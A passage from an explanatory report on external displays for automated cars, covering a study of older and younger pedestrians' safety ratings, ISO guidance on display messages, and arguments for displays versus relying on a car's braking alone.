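Older pedestrians may have more to gain, since they find it harder to judge a car's movement. Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (the joystick experiment described earlier has the same main title), asked 20 younger adults and 20 older ones, aged about 67 on average, to rate how safely an automated car yielded. The car braked in four ways, including an emergency stop, and halted either 2 or 5 metres away. Participants rated each approach both as a pedestrian in virtual reality and as a passenger in a simulator.

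Without a display, the older group rated the same manoeuvres as safer from the pavement than from inside the car, while the younger group rated them about the same from both. This suggests that the older participants had trouble judging the braking from outside. When a display projected a flashing amber crosswalk onto the road while the car braked and a green one once it had stopped, the older group's ratings became similar to the younger group's.

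This result is promising because the display seems to have helped with something that older people find difficult. But nobody had to cross, and everyone rated the approaches without the display first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

### What the ISO guidance asks for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two documents on external displays, ISO/TR 23049:2018 and ISO/PAS 23735:2025. According to Lee and Domeyer, the guidance is that any display on a car should match the car's motion. It should not advise other road users what to do, because no designer can allow for every situation. It should also have as few messages as possible, and no more than three.

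Lee and Domeyer stress that neither document takes a position on whether cars need displays. A manufacturer could follow the guidance by fitting none.

Several of the displays in these trials would not comply. The display that helped older people ended with a green pedestrian and the words "Please Cross" in French. Ye and colleagues' display also gave advice, "Walk", and their results show that this is dangerous when traffic in another lane is still moving. The Swedish strip gave no advice, but it used four signals at the zebra crossing, and the team cut these to three only for the car park.

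The rule against contradictions is hard to follow because a car may light its yielding signal and then have to change its plan, perhaps when another vehicle swerves towards it. The car could avoid this by lighting the signal only once it is certain to stop, but the signal would then add less to what the pedestrian can already see from the car's braking.

### The case for displays and the case for motion alone

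Displays could be most useful when a car's motion is a poor guide to what it will do next. The Swedish strip, for example, had separate signals for a stationary car that was waiting and one that was about to set off. A display could also show that a car is slowing for the pedestrian and not for a queue further on, which a driver can sometimes make clear with a wave. *Study in the Hi-Drive project* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes changing displays, coordinated with the car's motion, as crucial for safe and efficient city traffic.

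One argument for relying on motion alone is the finding that most people already cross in front of a driverless car that brakes clearly. They learned as children to recognize a slowing car, so they don't have to learn each manufacturer's symbols. An automated car can also make its motion easier to read by braking earlier or stopping further back. That might save much of the second or so that a display saves, without adding a signal that could be wrong.

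Even a small added risk of collision could outweigh the time a display saves. If a pedestrian would give up a million seconds to avoid a collision, as the earlier example supposed, a display that saves her 1.1 seconds is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra collision in about 900,000 crossings. No trial with a few dozen people could detect a risk that small. A display that also prevented collisions, for example by helping older people recognise a car that isn't stopping, could justify a higher risk, but none of these trials was large enough to measure that benefit either.
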